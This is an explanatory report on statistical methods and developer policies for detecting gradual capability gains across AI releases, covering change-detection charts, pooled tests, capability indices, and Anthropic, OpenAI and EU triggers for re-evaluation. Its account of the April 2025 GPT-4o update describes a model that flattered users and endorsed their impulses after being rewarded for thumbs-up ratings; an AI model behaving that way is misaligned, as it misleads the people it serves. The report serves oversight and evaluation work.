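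If a developer tested four checkpoints per release and their errors were independent, a chart with h = 4 would detect a lasting gain of one standard error after about two releases instead of eight. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model tested on the same tasks, so their errors are probably correlated. Early checkpoints will also be weaker than the finished reference model and keep the total at 0. Only late checkpoints are comparable, and only if they receive the same instruction training and elicitation as the reference model, since a model that cannot yet follow directions may fail a task it has the knowledge to do.

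### Uses on language models so far

Most published work uses these charts to detect changes within a single conversation or answer. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o mini to detect a planned drift during long dialogues, then applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold on another measure detected 11 on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but it also raised false alarms on 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues with no drift. Limits tuned on one model line may therefore not suit another.

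*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to find the point in an answer where a model starts making things up. A version that assumed normally distributed data took 41 tokens to respond, far longer than the theoretical minimum, because the 33 measurements it combined were not normally distributed.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) comes closer to monitoring releases. It repeatedly recorded the probabilities that commercial services gave to tokens, and flagged a change when its test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above the running average. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 services from seven providers. This method can reveal an unannounced update, which would be a good reason to rerun a screening evaluation, but it doesn't show whether the model became more capable.

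Xie argues, without presenting data, that developers should monitor models in use with change-detection methods and tie each alarm to a response, such as an audit, human review or suspension of a feature. The studies of successive versions that Kaplan reviews mostly compare scores at a few dates, and none includes the smallest change it could have detected. No published study appears to have used a CUSUM chart or an e-detector to track dangerous-capability scores across releases.

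## Combining many evaluations when none stands out

The charts above follow one measurement through many releases. For each release, a developer also has many measurements, on biology, hacking, AI research and more, and must decide what they mean together. Judging every test separately will produce statistically significant gains that are only noise, but correcting strictly for the number of tests can hide a small rise across all of them.

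### Twenty tests, two mistakes

Suppose a release is no better than the reference model, and the developer tests for a gain on twenty independent evaluations, each at the 5% significance level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each evaluation must be significant at 0.25%, which requires a z of 2.81 instead of 1.645 in a one-sided test. The Holm correction is slightly less strict. It applies the same limit to the strongest result, divides the 5% by 19 for the second strongest and by 18 for the third, and stops at the first result that fails. Both corrections keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related.

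But either one can hide a real gain. The first section described a release that truly gains 2 points on each of twenty evaluations, with an expected z of about 0.5 on each. With the Bonferroni correction, the chance that at least one evaluation is significant is about 18%. If the analyst instead tests the sum of the twenty results, the chance of detecting the gain is 68%.

### Adding up the results

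To combine m evaluations, the analyst adds their z values and divides by the standard deviation that the sum would have if nothing had changed:

combined z = (sum of the z values) / √(m × (1 + (m − 1) × r))

Here r is the average correlation between the errors of two evaluations. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the divisor is √m. Ten evaluations with a z of 1 each then give a combined z of 10/√10, or about 3.2. No single result would stand out, but chance would produce a combined z this high only about once in 1,300 comparisons.

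If r is 0.3, the divisor grows from 3.2 to 6.1 and the combined z falls to 1.6, a result that chance would produce one time in twenty. The table shows the combined z for different numbers of evaluations, each with a z of 1:

| Evaluations | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 3.2 | 1.8 |

When evaluations have correlated errors, adding more of them soon stops helping, because their results contain the same errors. The correlation can come from a shared grader, a slow server on the day of the test, or tasks that appear in more than one set. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will also get too many false alarms. With ten evaluations and a correlation of 0.3, a combined test at the 5% level that assumes independence would raise a false alarm about 20% of the time.

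A developer can check for correlated errors between evaluations by running the whole set on the reference model several times, on different days. If the total varies more between runs than it would if the errors were independent, the developer should divide the change in the total by this larger spread. Using a different grader or harness for some of the evaluations would reduce the correlation.

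### A broad rise or one sharp jump

A sum is sensitive to a rise that many evaluations share. For a jump in a single dangerous skill, a better statistic is the maximum, the largest z of the set, with a limit that allows for the number of evaluations. A developer can also use both and give each half of the allowed false alarms. For ten independent evaluations, the chances of an alarm are:

| True change | Sum | Maximum | Both, at 2.5% each |
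|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | Just under 5% |
| Expected z of 1 on all ten | 94% | 45% | 89% |
| Expected z of 4 on one, 0 on the rest | 35% | 93% | 90% |

Using both tests reduces power by a few percentage points in each case but avoids the serious weakness that either has alone. A developer rarely knows beforehand which kind of change a release will bring, so using both is the sensible default.

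A sum also lets losses cancel gains. If a test of virus design has a z of 4 and nine other evaluations each have a z of −0.5, the total is −0.5. The developer should therefore calculate a separate sum for each risk area, such as biology or cybersecurity, and leave out harmless skills. It can then take the maximum z across all the individual evaluations.

### Three tests on real benchmarks

Kübler and colleagues, whose work on compressed models was described earlier, offer three tests that combine benchmarks. They designed the tests to find losses, but an analyst can use the same calculations to find gains by swapping the two models.

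- The pooled test adds up the discordant questions from every benchmark, as if they formed one large test, and applies McNemar's test to the totals.
- The max drop test calculates the z from McNemar's test for each benchmark, counting losses as positive, and keeps the largest. To find out how large it would be by chance, the analyst tosses a simulated fair coin for every discordant question, records the largest z and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of rounds that match or exceed the real result.
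- Fisher's method starts from the p-value of each benchmark and calculates −2 × (sum of ln p). If nothing has changed, this total follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve whose shape depends only on the number of benchmarks.

Fisher's method is a compromise between summing the z values and taking their maximum. For ten evaluations that each have a z of 1, it gives a p-value of 1.2%, compared with 0.08% for the sum. For one evaluation with a z of 4 and nine with a z of 0, it gives 3%, compared with 10% for the sum and 0.03% for the maximum.

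The team simulated sets of 1 to 20 benchmarks, with 500 to 10,000 questions in each and 10% of the questions discordant. When scores fell slightly on every benchmark, the pooled test detected the decline most often. When scores fell on only one, the max drop test was best, and adding unaffected benchmarks made detection harder. Fisher's method ranked between the two tests in both cases.

Two compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B show the difference on real data. One stored part of its working memory at lower precision and lost 0.79 points over six benchmarks:

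| Benchmark | Questions lost | Questions gained |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 448 | 347 |
| MMLU-Pro | 479 | 393 |
| Big Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 250 | 234 |
| Graduate-level science | 25 | 25 |
| Following instructions | 23 | 23 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 1,241 | 1,042 |

The pooled test detects the loss with a p-value of less than 1 in 50,000, and the other two tests also detect it. Someone who only counted how many benchmarks rose or fell would have found three down, two level and one up, and might have called the results mixed.

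The other version stored the model's weights at lower precision. It got 577 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 549 right that the original had got wrong, so the pooled test detected no significant change (p = 21%). But on the graduate-level science questions, it lost 17 and gained only 4. The max drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 1.3%. This could still be luck, since at least one of the team's 17 comparisons would give a p-value that low about a fifth of the time by chance. But a narrow gain in a dangerous science would look like the same pattern in reverse, with a change on one small test that is hard to detect once the results are pooled with those of larger tests.

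The pooled test gives every question equal weight, and almost half of the 25,282 questions came from MMLU-Pro. In a safety evaluation, a quiz of 2,000 biology questions would outweigh an agent evaluation with 40 laboratory-planning tasks, even if the agent tasks were much better evidence of danger. Adding z values gives each evaluation equal weight, but the result then depends on how the developer divides tasks into evaluations, as it does for the max drop test and Fisher's method. For example, splitting one test into five subtests counts it five times. The developer should therefore choose the groups before seeing any scores.

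Kübler and colleagues suggest flagging a model if any of the three tests is significant. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate could reach 15%, though in their simulations it was usually lower. A developer who wants to guarantee a combined rate of no more than 5% can run each test at about 1.7%.

### Comparing several models on the same questions

The number of comparisons also grows with the number of models. A developer comparing a new release, the previous release, the reference model and the company's most capable model has six pairs to test. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% significance level produced at least one false alarm in 19% of simulations. The rate would have been 26% if the tests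 were independent, but pairs that share a model tend to produce false alarms together. A Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4%.

Mandujano Reyes proposes analysing all the models at once, by treating each score as a sum of parts:

score = overall average + model effect + subject effect + question effect + noise

The analyst wants to estimate the model effects. The subject and question effects describe how hard each subject and question is for all the models, and separating them from the noise has the same benefit as pairing. This is called a mixed model because it combines fixed effects for the models with random effects for the questions. The analyst first runs a single test of whether the models differ, and compares pairs of models, correcting for multiple comparisons, only if that test finds a difference.

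In a trial on real data, six small open models answered 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects and scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. Two of those three were also significant under the mixed model. The third narrowly missed, with a p-value of 0.34% against a threshold of 0.33%, which is a good reason not to treat any such threshold as a sharp line. Leaving out the question effect removed the benefit of pairing, which raised the standard error of a difference between two models from 1.30 to 1.57 points.

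A developer could use the same statistical model with evaluations in place of subjects. But it includes only one effect for each AI model, which applies equally to all evaluations, so a gain on just one evaluation would mostly be counted as noise. Detecting such a gain requires an additional term for each combination of AI model and evaluation.

### One scale for many benchmarks

These methods all require models evaluated on the same tests. Over longer periods, developers replace old benchmarks with harder ones, so no single test covers every model. A capability index still puts all the models on one scale. The best-known public example is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, combines more than 40 benchmarks.

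The usual basis for such a scale is item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who sat different papers. Applied to benchmarks, its basic formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Software adjusts all the C, D and a values together until the expected scores fit the published ones as closely as possible. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so its designers set both by convention, for example by assigning values to two well-known models.

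Three invented models show how the method connects tests. Assume that a is 1 for both benchmarks:

| Model | Easy benchmark (D = 0) | Hard benchmark (D = 3) | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| New | Not tested | 50% | 3 |

The old and new models were never tested on the same benchmark, but the middle model was tested on both benchmarks, and the gap between its scores shows how much harder the second one is. The new model is therefore 3 units above the old one, and the formula predicts that the new model would score 95% on the easy benchmark. This method generalizes the linking through an intermediate model described earlier and has the same weakness, because an error in the middle model's scores would shift the whole scale.

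An index also works better for scores near the ceiling, because it measures a gain by the change in the odds of success. It averages the noise across many tests, so it can reveal a broad rise that is too small to detect on any one of them. The tests' errors may still be correlated, and will be if a developer has trained its models with many public benchmarks in mind.

### Whether progress is on trend

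With a single scale, a developer can draw a line through past models' scores and check whether a new model lies above it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses this kind of evidence in its assessment of AI research. It concludes that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

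That explanation may be right, but it was given after the score. It also matters only for predicting the next model, because an above-trend gain brings a model equally close to a dangerous ability whether it comes from more chips or from AI systems improving their successors. The company's account has since shifted. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in an interview on 29 November, the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the recent gains. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks before 18 November.

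The size of a step also depends on which earlier model it is measured from. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the model 53 points on a separate public index. That is 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model in the same class, but only 12 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its cheaper line. A trend line that mixes the two classes will look different from one that separates them.

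Few models contribute to any one trend, so a departure has to be large before it means much. Suppose a developer has index scores for six evenly spaced releases, which lie a typical distance s from a straight line. The forecast for the seventh is uncertain because its own score will scatter and because six points do not fix the line exactly:

standard error of the forecast = s × √(1 + 1/6 + 3.5²/17.5) = 1.37s

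The 3.5 is the distance from the middle of the six releases to the seventh, and 17.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the six from their middle. With so few points, s is uncertain, which raises the one-sided 5% limit from 1.645 standard errors to 2.13. The seventh release would have to be 2.9s above the line to be significant. If the trend is 2 points per release and s is 1 point, a release that gains 4 points, twice the usual amount, is only 2 points above the line, so the gain is not significant.

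More data give a clearer estimate, but the range is still wide. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic that METR published that November. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the worked example, the threshold would be reached at the eighth release instead of the tenth at the low end of that range, and at the fourth at the high end. Anthropic has made the rate of progress itself a threshold, as the next section explains.

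### Narrow gains that a general index misses

A single capability number works well only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything, and dangerous skills do not always follow this pattern. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a model that scored far above human experts on biology tests but, according to outside testers, was less capable than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack.

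Suppose an index weights 40 benchmarks equally, and a release improves on only one, a biology test, where its score rises from 30% to 60%. On the scale of the formula above, that is a gain of 1.25 units, so the index rises by about 0.03. It would rise by the same amount if a release moved from 50% to 50.8% on every benchmark. Neither change would show up on a trend line, but the first might be enough to call for new safeguards.

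A general index can give a developer a reason to run a full evaluation, but a normal score is not a good reason to skip one. The developer should also keep a separate scale for each risk area. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on research with more than 30 systems, covers cyber, chemistry and biology as separate domains.

The general index can still help find narrow gains, because it predicts a release's score on each test. If the index predicts 32% on a biology test and the release scores 45%, the 13-point excess points to something specific to biology, perhaps a change in the training data. The analyst can compare the release's largest excess with the largest excesses of past models, which is another form of the maximum test. Leaked answers can also cause an excess, so the next step is to test the release on new tasks.

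### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Every method so far assumes that at least one evaluation responds to the change. This assumption failed when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

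OpenAI often tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them in one model. This update included changes to how the model used feedback from users, its memory of past conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward during training for answers that users rated thumbs-up rather than thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

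The combined model then did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' unease. It released the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April, staff could see the sycophancy in real use and changed the model's instructions to limit it. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

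This was a change in GPT-4o's behaviour, not its capabilities, and no capability threshold was involved. But a dangerous capability could escape notice in the same way. Testing changes separately does not show what they will do together, so a developer has to evaluate the exact model it plans to release. For example, two training changes that each slightly improve a model's skill at planning experiments might improve it a lot in combination.

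Pooling would not have helped either. If none of twenty evaluations measures what changed, their sum and their maximum will both look normal. The trial with users was probably misleading. OpenAI counts thumbs-up ratings among the measures in such trials, and it had just trained the model to earn them, so the trial was likely to favour the change that caused the problem. A safety evaluation would have the same flaw if its tasks resembled those used to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, because good results would then be weak evidence of how the model handles other kinds of requests.

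The testers' remarks were the only warning before release. OpenAI has since promised to block launches because of such judgements even when the numbers look good, and says it learned that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". A developer can treat expert unease as another result in the maximum test. If even one specialist finds a release surprisingly good at something dangerous, that justifies a closer look, whatever the average shows. Expert judgement matters more for dangerous capabilities than it did for GPT-4o's flattery. Millions of people could notice the flattery within a weekend, but few ordinary users would ask the questions that reveal a new skill in making weapons, and those who did might not report it.

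## What now obliges a developer to evaluate again

A developer that finds signs of a gain in a new release does not have to investigate further unless a policy or a law requires it. The policies are voluntary. The two most detailed are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, and the Preparedness Framework of OpenAI, whose second version dates from April 2025. The European Union and California have added legal duties. These rules rely on five kinds of trigger:

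| Type of trigger | Example | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Anthropic: a fourfold rise in effective compute | Dropped in February 2026 | Misses gains that need little extra training |
| Elapsed time | Anthropic: a risk report every 3 to 6 months | In force | Allows more change between reports when progress speeds up |
| Measured score | OpenAI: an automated test reaches a preset score | In force | Works only if the tests cover the danger |
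| Judgement | Anthropic: a model is "significantly more capable" | In force | Sets no size of change |
| Change of deployment | OpenAI: releasing a model's weights | In force | Misses gains in the model itself |

Few of these rules demand a full evaluation outright. Most require a written analysis and let the developer decide how much testing it needs.

### Effective compute and the fourfold rule

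Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and the methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute rises ninefold. The developer knows how much computing power it used but has to estimate the gain in efficiency, for example by estimating how much computing power the old methods would have needed to produce an equally good model.

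Suppose training the reference model took 1 unit of computing power and training the new model took 2. If the old methods would have needed 5 units to predict text as accurately as the new model, effective compute has risen fivefold and an evaluation is due. A figure of 3.5 units would not require one. The developer never trained a model that large with the old methods, so it estimates the figure by extending a curve fitted to smaller models.

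Even an accurate figure would not measure how dangerous a model had become, because predicting text is only loosely related to skills such as breaking into a network, and much of the recent progress has come after the initial training. OpenAI says it releases models more often partly because advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. Anthropic therefore also needed the time limit to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

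The policy also called for a safety buffer of six times the effective compute, so that a model that passed should, in principle, have stayed below the threshold until the next evaluation, at four times. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish this buffer. Its staff could not make confident predictions with their methods, so they relied on observation and rough forecasts. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need numerical predictions later.

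The three-month limit caused a different problem. One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic concluded that the short interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements after training. The longer interval allows more careful evaluations, which can find abilities that rushed ones miss, but it also gives small gains twice as long to add up.

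The fourfold rule did have one important strength. By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, the comparison was with the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. Small rises therefore multiplied together. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, and releases came every 69 days, as in the Opus series, the figures would be:

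| Release | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the last full evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Second | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Third | 1.5 times | 3.5 times |
| Fourth | 1.5 times | 5.3 times |

No release comes near a fourfold rise over the previous one, but the fourth release passes that mark when measured from the last full evaluation. In this example, the six-month limit would have applied earlier, shortly before the third release.

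### From a number to "significantly more capable"

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced this system in February 2026. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded the abilities of Opus 4.5. Deciding whether a model did so required judgement, but the comparison was always with Opus 4.5.

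Under version 3.4 of its policy, the current version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. That set of models grows with each analysis, so the policy has no fixed reference for comparison. A model used only inside the company requires an extra analysis if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those of the models already analysed. Anthropic must publish within 30 days of judging that a model meets the relevant condition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still linked to version 3.4 as the company's policy on 12 November.

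An earlier analysis can be in a risk report, a system card or any other public document, so each analysis Anthropic publishes raises the bar for the next extra one. If the developer in the worked example published a risk analysis with every release, each 2-point gain would be too small to trigger the rule, and the tenth release would reach the threshold without an extra analysis.

Anthropic publishes system cards for its main releases, so in practice each gets some analysis. The policy's weakness is that it doesn't require this analysis to compare the new model with any model older than the previous one.

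The periodic risk report limits how far this can go. In it, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains from each kind of threat and say whether it believes its models have crossed the policy's thresholds. Whether they have crossed depends on how dangerous the models are now, regardless of which model came before. A report covers models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might wait about seven months for the next report. At the pace of the Opus series, Anthropic could release about three more models in that time. In the worked example, they would add 6 points, which is acceptable if the threshold is 20 points away but far too much if it is 5 points away.

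A risk report isn't necessarily a full evaluation, however. It must include evaluations of each model's abilities, but the policy does not specify uplift trials or expert red teaming, and Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, which a schedule measured in months cannot guard against.

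Anthropic also has one trigger based on how it deploys a model. If the company is using an internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, it must include that model in its next risk report, whether or not the model's scores have risen.

### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusual because a series of small steps can cross it. One way to reach it is with a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other depends on the pace of progress across models. Under version 3.4, three conditions must all hold:

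- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
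- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally rises ninefold a year, it would have to rise 81-fold in that year. Doubling the productivity of researchers isn't enough, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, but readers could not tell whether that meant AI progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified AI progress. Version 3.4 then excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing down. The exclusion makes sense for a threshold meant to capture runaway self-improvement, but it makes the threshold less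 useful for detecting small steps, because AI could be doing a growing share of the work for some time before the threshold applies.

The public record shows how difficult the measurement is. Zinner reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's later estimate of the acceleration, described in the previous section, ranged from 1.3 to 3, which is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

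The company's position then changed over 15 days, in the documents for its share sale. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the 10 November statement is about where the company's research is heading.

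Allowing a forecast to trigger the rule is an improvement, because benchmark results can reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and the next models may be well advanced by then. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz's summary of that assessment attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which is directly relevant to the second condition.

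Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to pursue several security and monitoring projects, including central logs of all critical AI development. AI systems would search these logs for signs of misconduct by staff or by other AI systems. The policy also requires at least one external reviewer when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic based its finding on future models, so it is unclear whether any current model crosses the threshold. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences.

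### OpenAI's rule for incremental updates

OpenAI's policy deals with minor releases more directly. Section 3.2 of the Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not already address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, including an important one used only inside the company
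- any significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

Versions derived from a model include distilled models, which are smaller and trained to imitate it. If the original was below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures for these versions unless there is reason to believe they are significantly more capable. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

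The last example applies only to a gain that is both *significant* and *unexpected*. A series of 2-point gains would be neither, because each gain is small and a forecast would predict the steady trend. The general condition could still cover one of these releases if the model were just below a threshold, since it would then have a plausible chance of reaching it. But OpenAI would have to test the update to know how close the model is, and the framework guarantees automated tests only for models that it already covers.

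OpenAI does more than this minimum. It published a system card addendum even for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra. Requiring developers to run the automated tests on every release would make that practice mandatory with little extra burden.

OpenAI runs the full set of automated tests on every covered model before release. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, which OpenAI calls a deep dive. If no test reaches its preset score, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing more. OpenAI describes deep dives as periodic checks on whether the automated tests still work, but sets no interval for them. The framework would therefore not require a deep dive by any particular date, even if the automated tests gradually became worse at measuring the real danger.

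The preset scores are designed to show that a model may already have reached a threshold. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was more cautious, with alert thresholds meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In the worked example, with a threshold of 50% and a gain of 2 points per release, a developer that tested every fifth release would need an alert at about 40%, because the score would rise 10 points between tests.

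### How OpenAI came to treat Astra as Critical

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

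OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the finding to expert assessments of the model and to internal evaluations over the previous few days, which had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity by agents. The announcement gave no scores, so outsiders could not tell whether a test had reached its preset level or the experts' opinion had decided the matter. OpenAI also said that Astra was not involved in a recent cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

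The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. At first the company paused only internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also isolated the test environments and began to monitor every agent that used the model, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development. On 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development for safety reasons. The company told reporters that its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but that the attack had shown how urgent they were.

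After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. The process took 27 days from the first finding to the public release.

OpenAI was right to act before it had proof. "Cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, as a non-inferiority test does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, describes this as a general practice. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not exclude the possibility, even without direct evidence that they had. The timing also helped, because evaluations before release gave OpenAI nearly four weeks to prepare. The framework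 also lets it test a chosen checkpoint during development when its forecasts suggest a severe risk.

But Astra was an easy case in one respect, because its advance was large enough to show up within days. The episode does not show that the same process would detect five small updates that added up to as much. It also leaves a gap for Astra's successors, because Critical is the highest level in the framework. Once a safeguards report covers Critical cyber risks, a later model has no higher threshold to reach. On a strict reading of the general condition in section 3.2, further gains in hacking ability would not require a new assessment, however large they were. OpenAI could still call for one by relying on its example about unexpected gains, or by deciding that the old safeguards report no longer applied.

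Since then OpenAI has moved some of its checks to earlier stages. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. The company was still working on a framework to turn this into rules. By 18 November, it had described separate protections for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and it now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This requirement is harder to avoid than a rule about significant increases because it does not depend on anyone noticing a gain.

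### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as those from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined when it came out, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs.

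Under the Code, a developer prepares a safety report, called a Model Report, for each model. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. OpenAI gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's abilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. If the developer causes the change itself, for instance by releasing an updated version, it must finish a full risk assessment before putting that version on the market. Of all current rules, this one comes closest to requiring developers to re-evaluate minor releases.

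This rule compares each release with the argument in the last report, which stays the same until the developer updates it. So five small gains can together undermine the argument even if none does so alone. Much depends on how precisely the developer wrote the argument. OpenAI has committed to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions were a score, such as 40% on the evaluation in the worked example, the fifth release would meet it. If the condition were only a "material change", the developer could argue at every release that the change was not material.

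The Code also sets a time limit. For its most capable models, a developer must consider an update every six months. OpenAI lists three cases in which it will not consider one necessary:

- The model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

OpenAI releases a new model every 52 days on average, so more than half of the time the next one is less than a month away. If each model were more capable than the last, the second exception would often apply. The exception does little harm if the new model gets a complete report of its own, but if that model is delayed, the old report stays out of date for longer.

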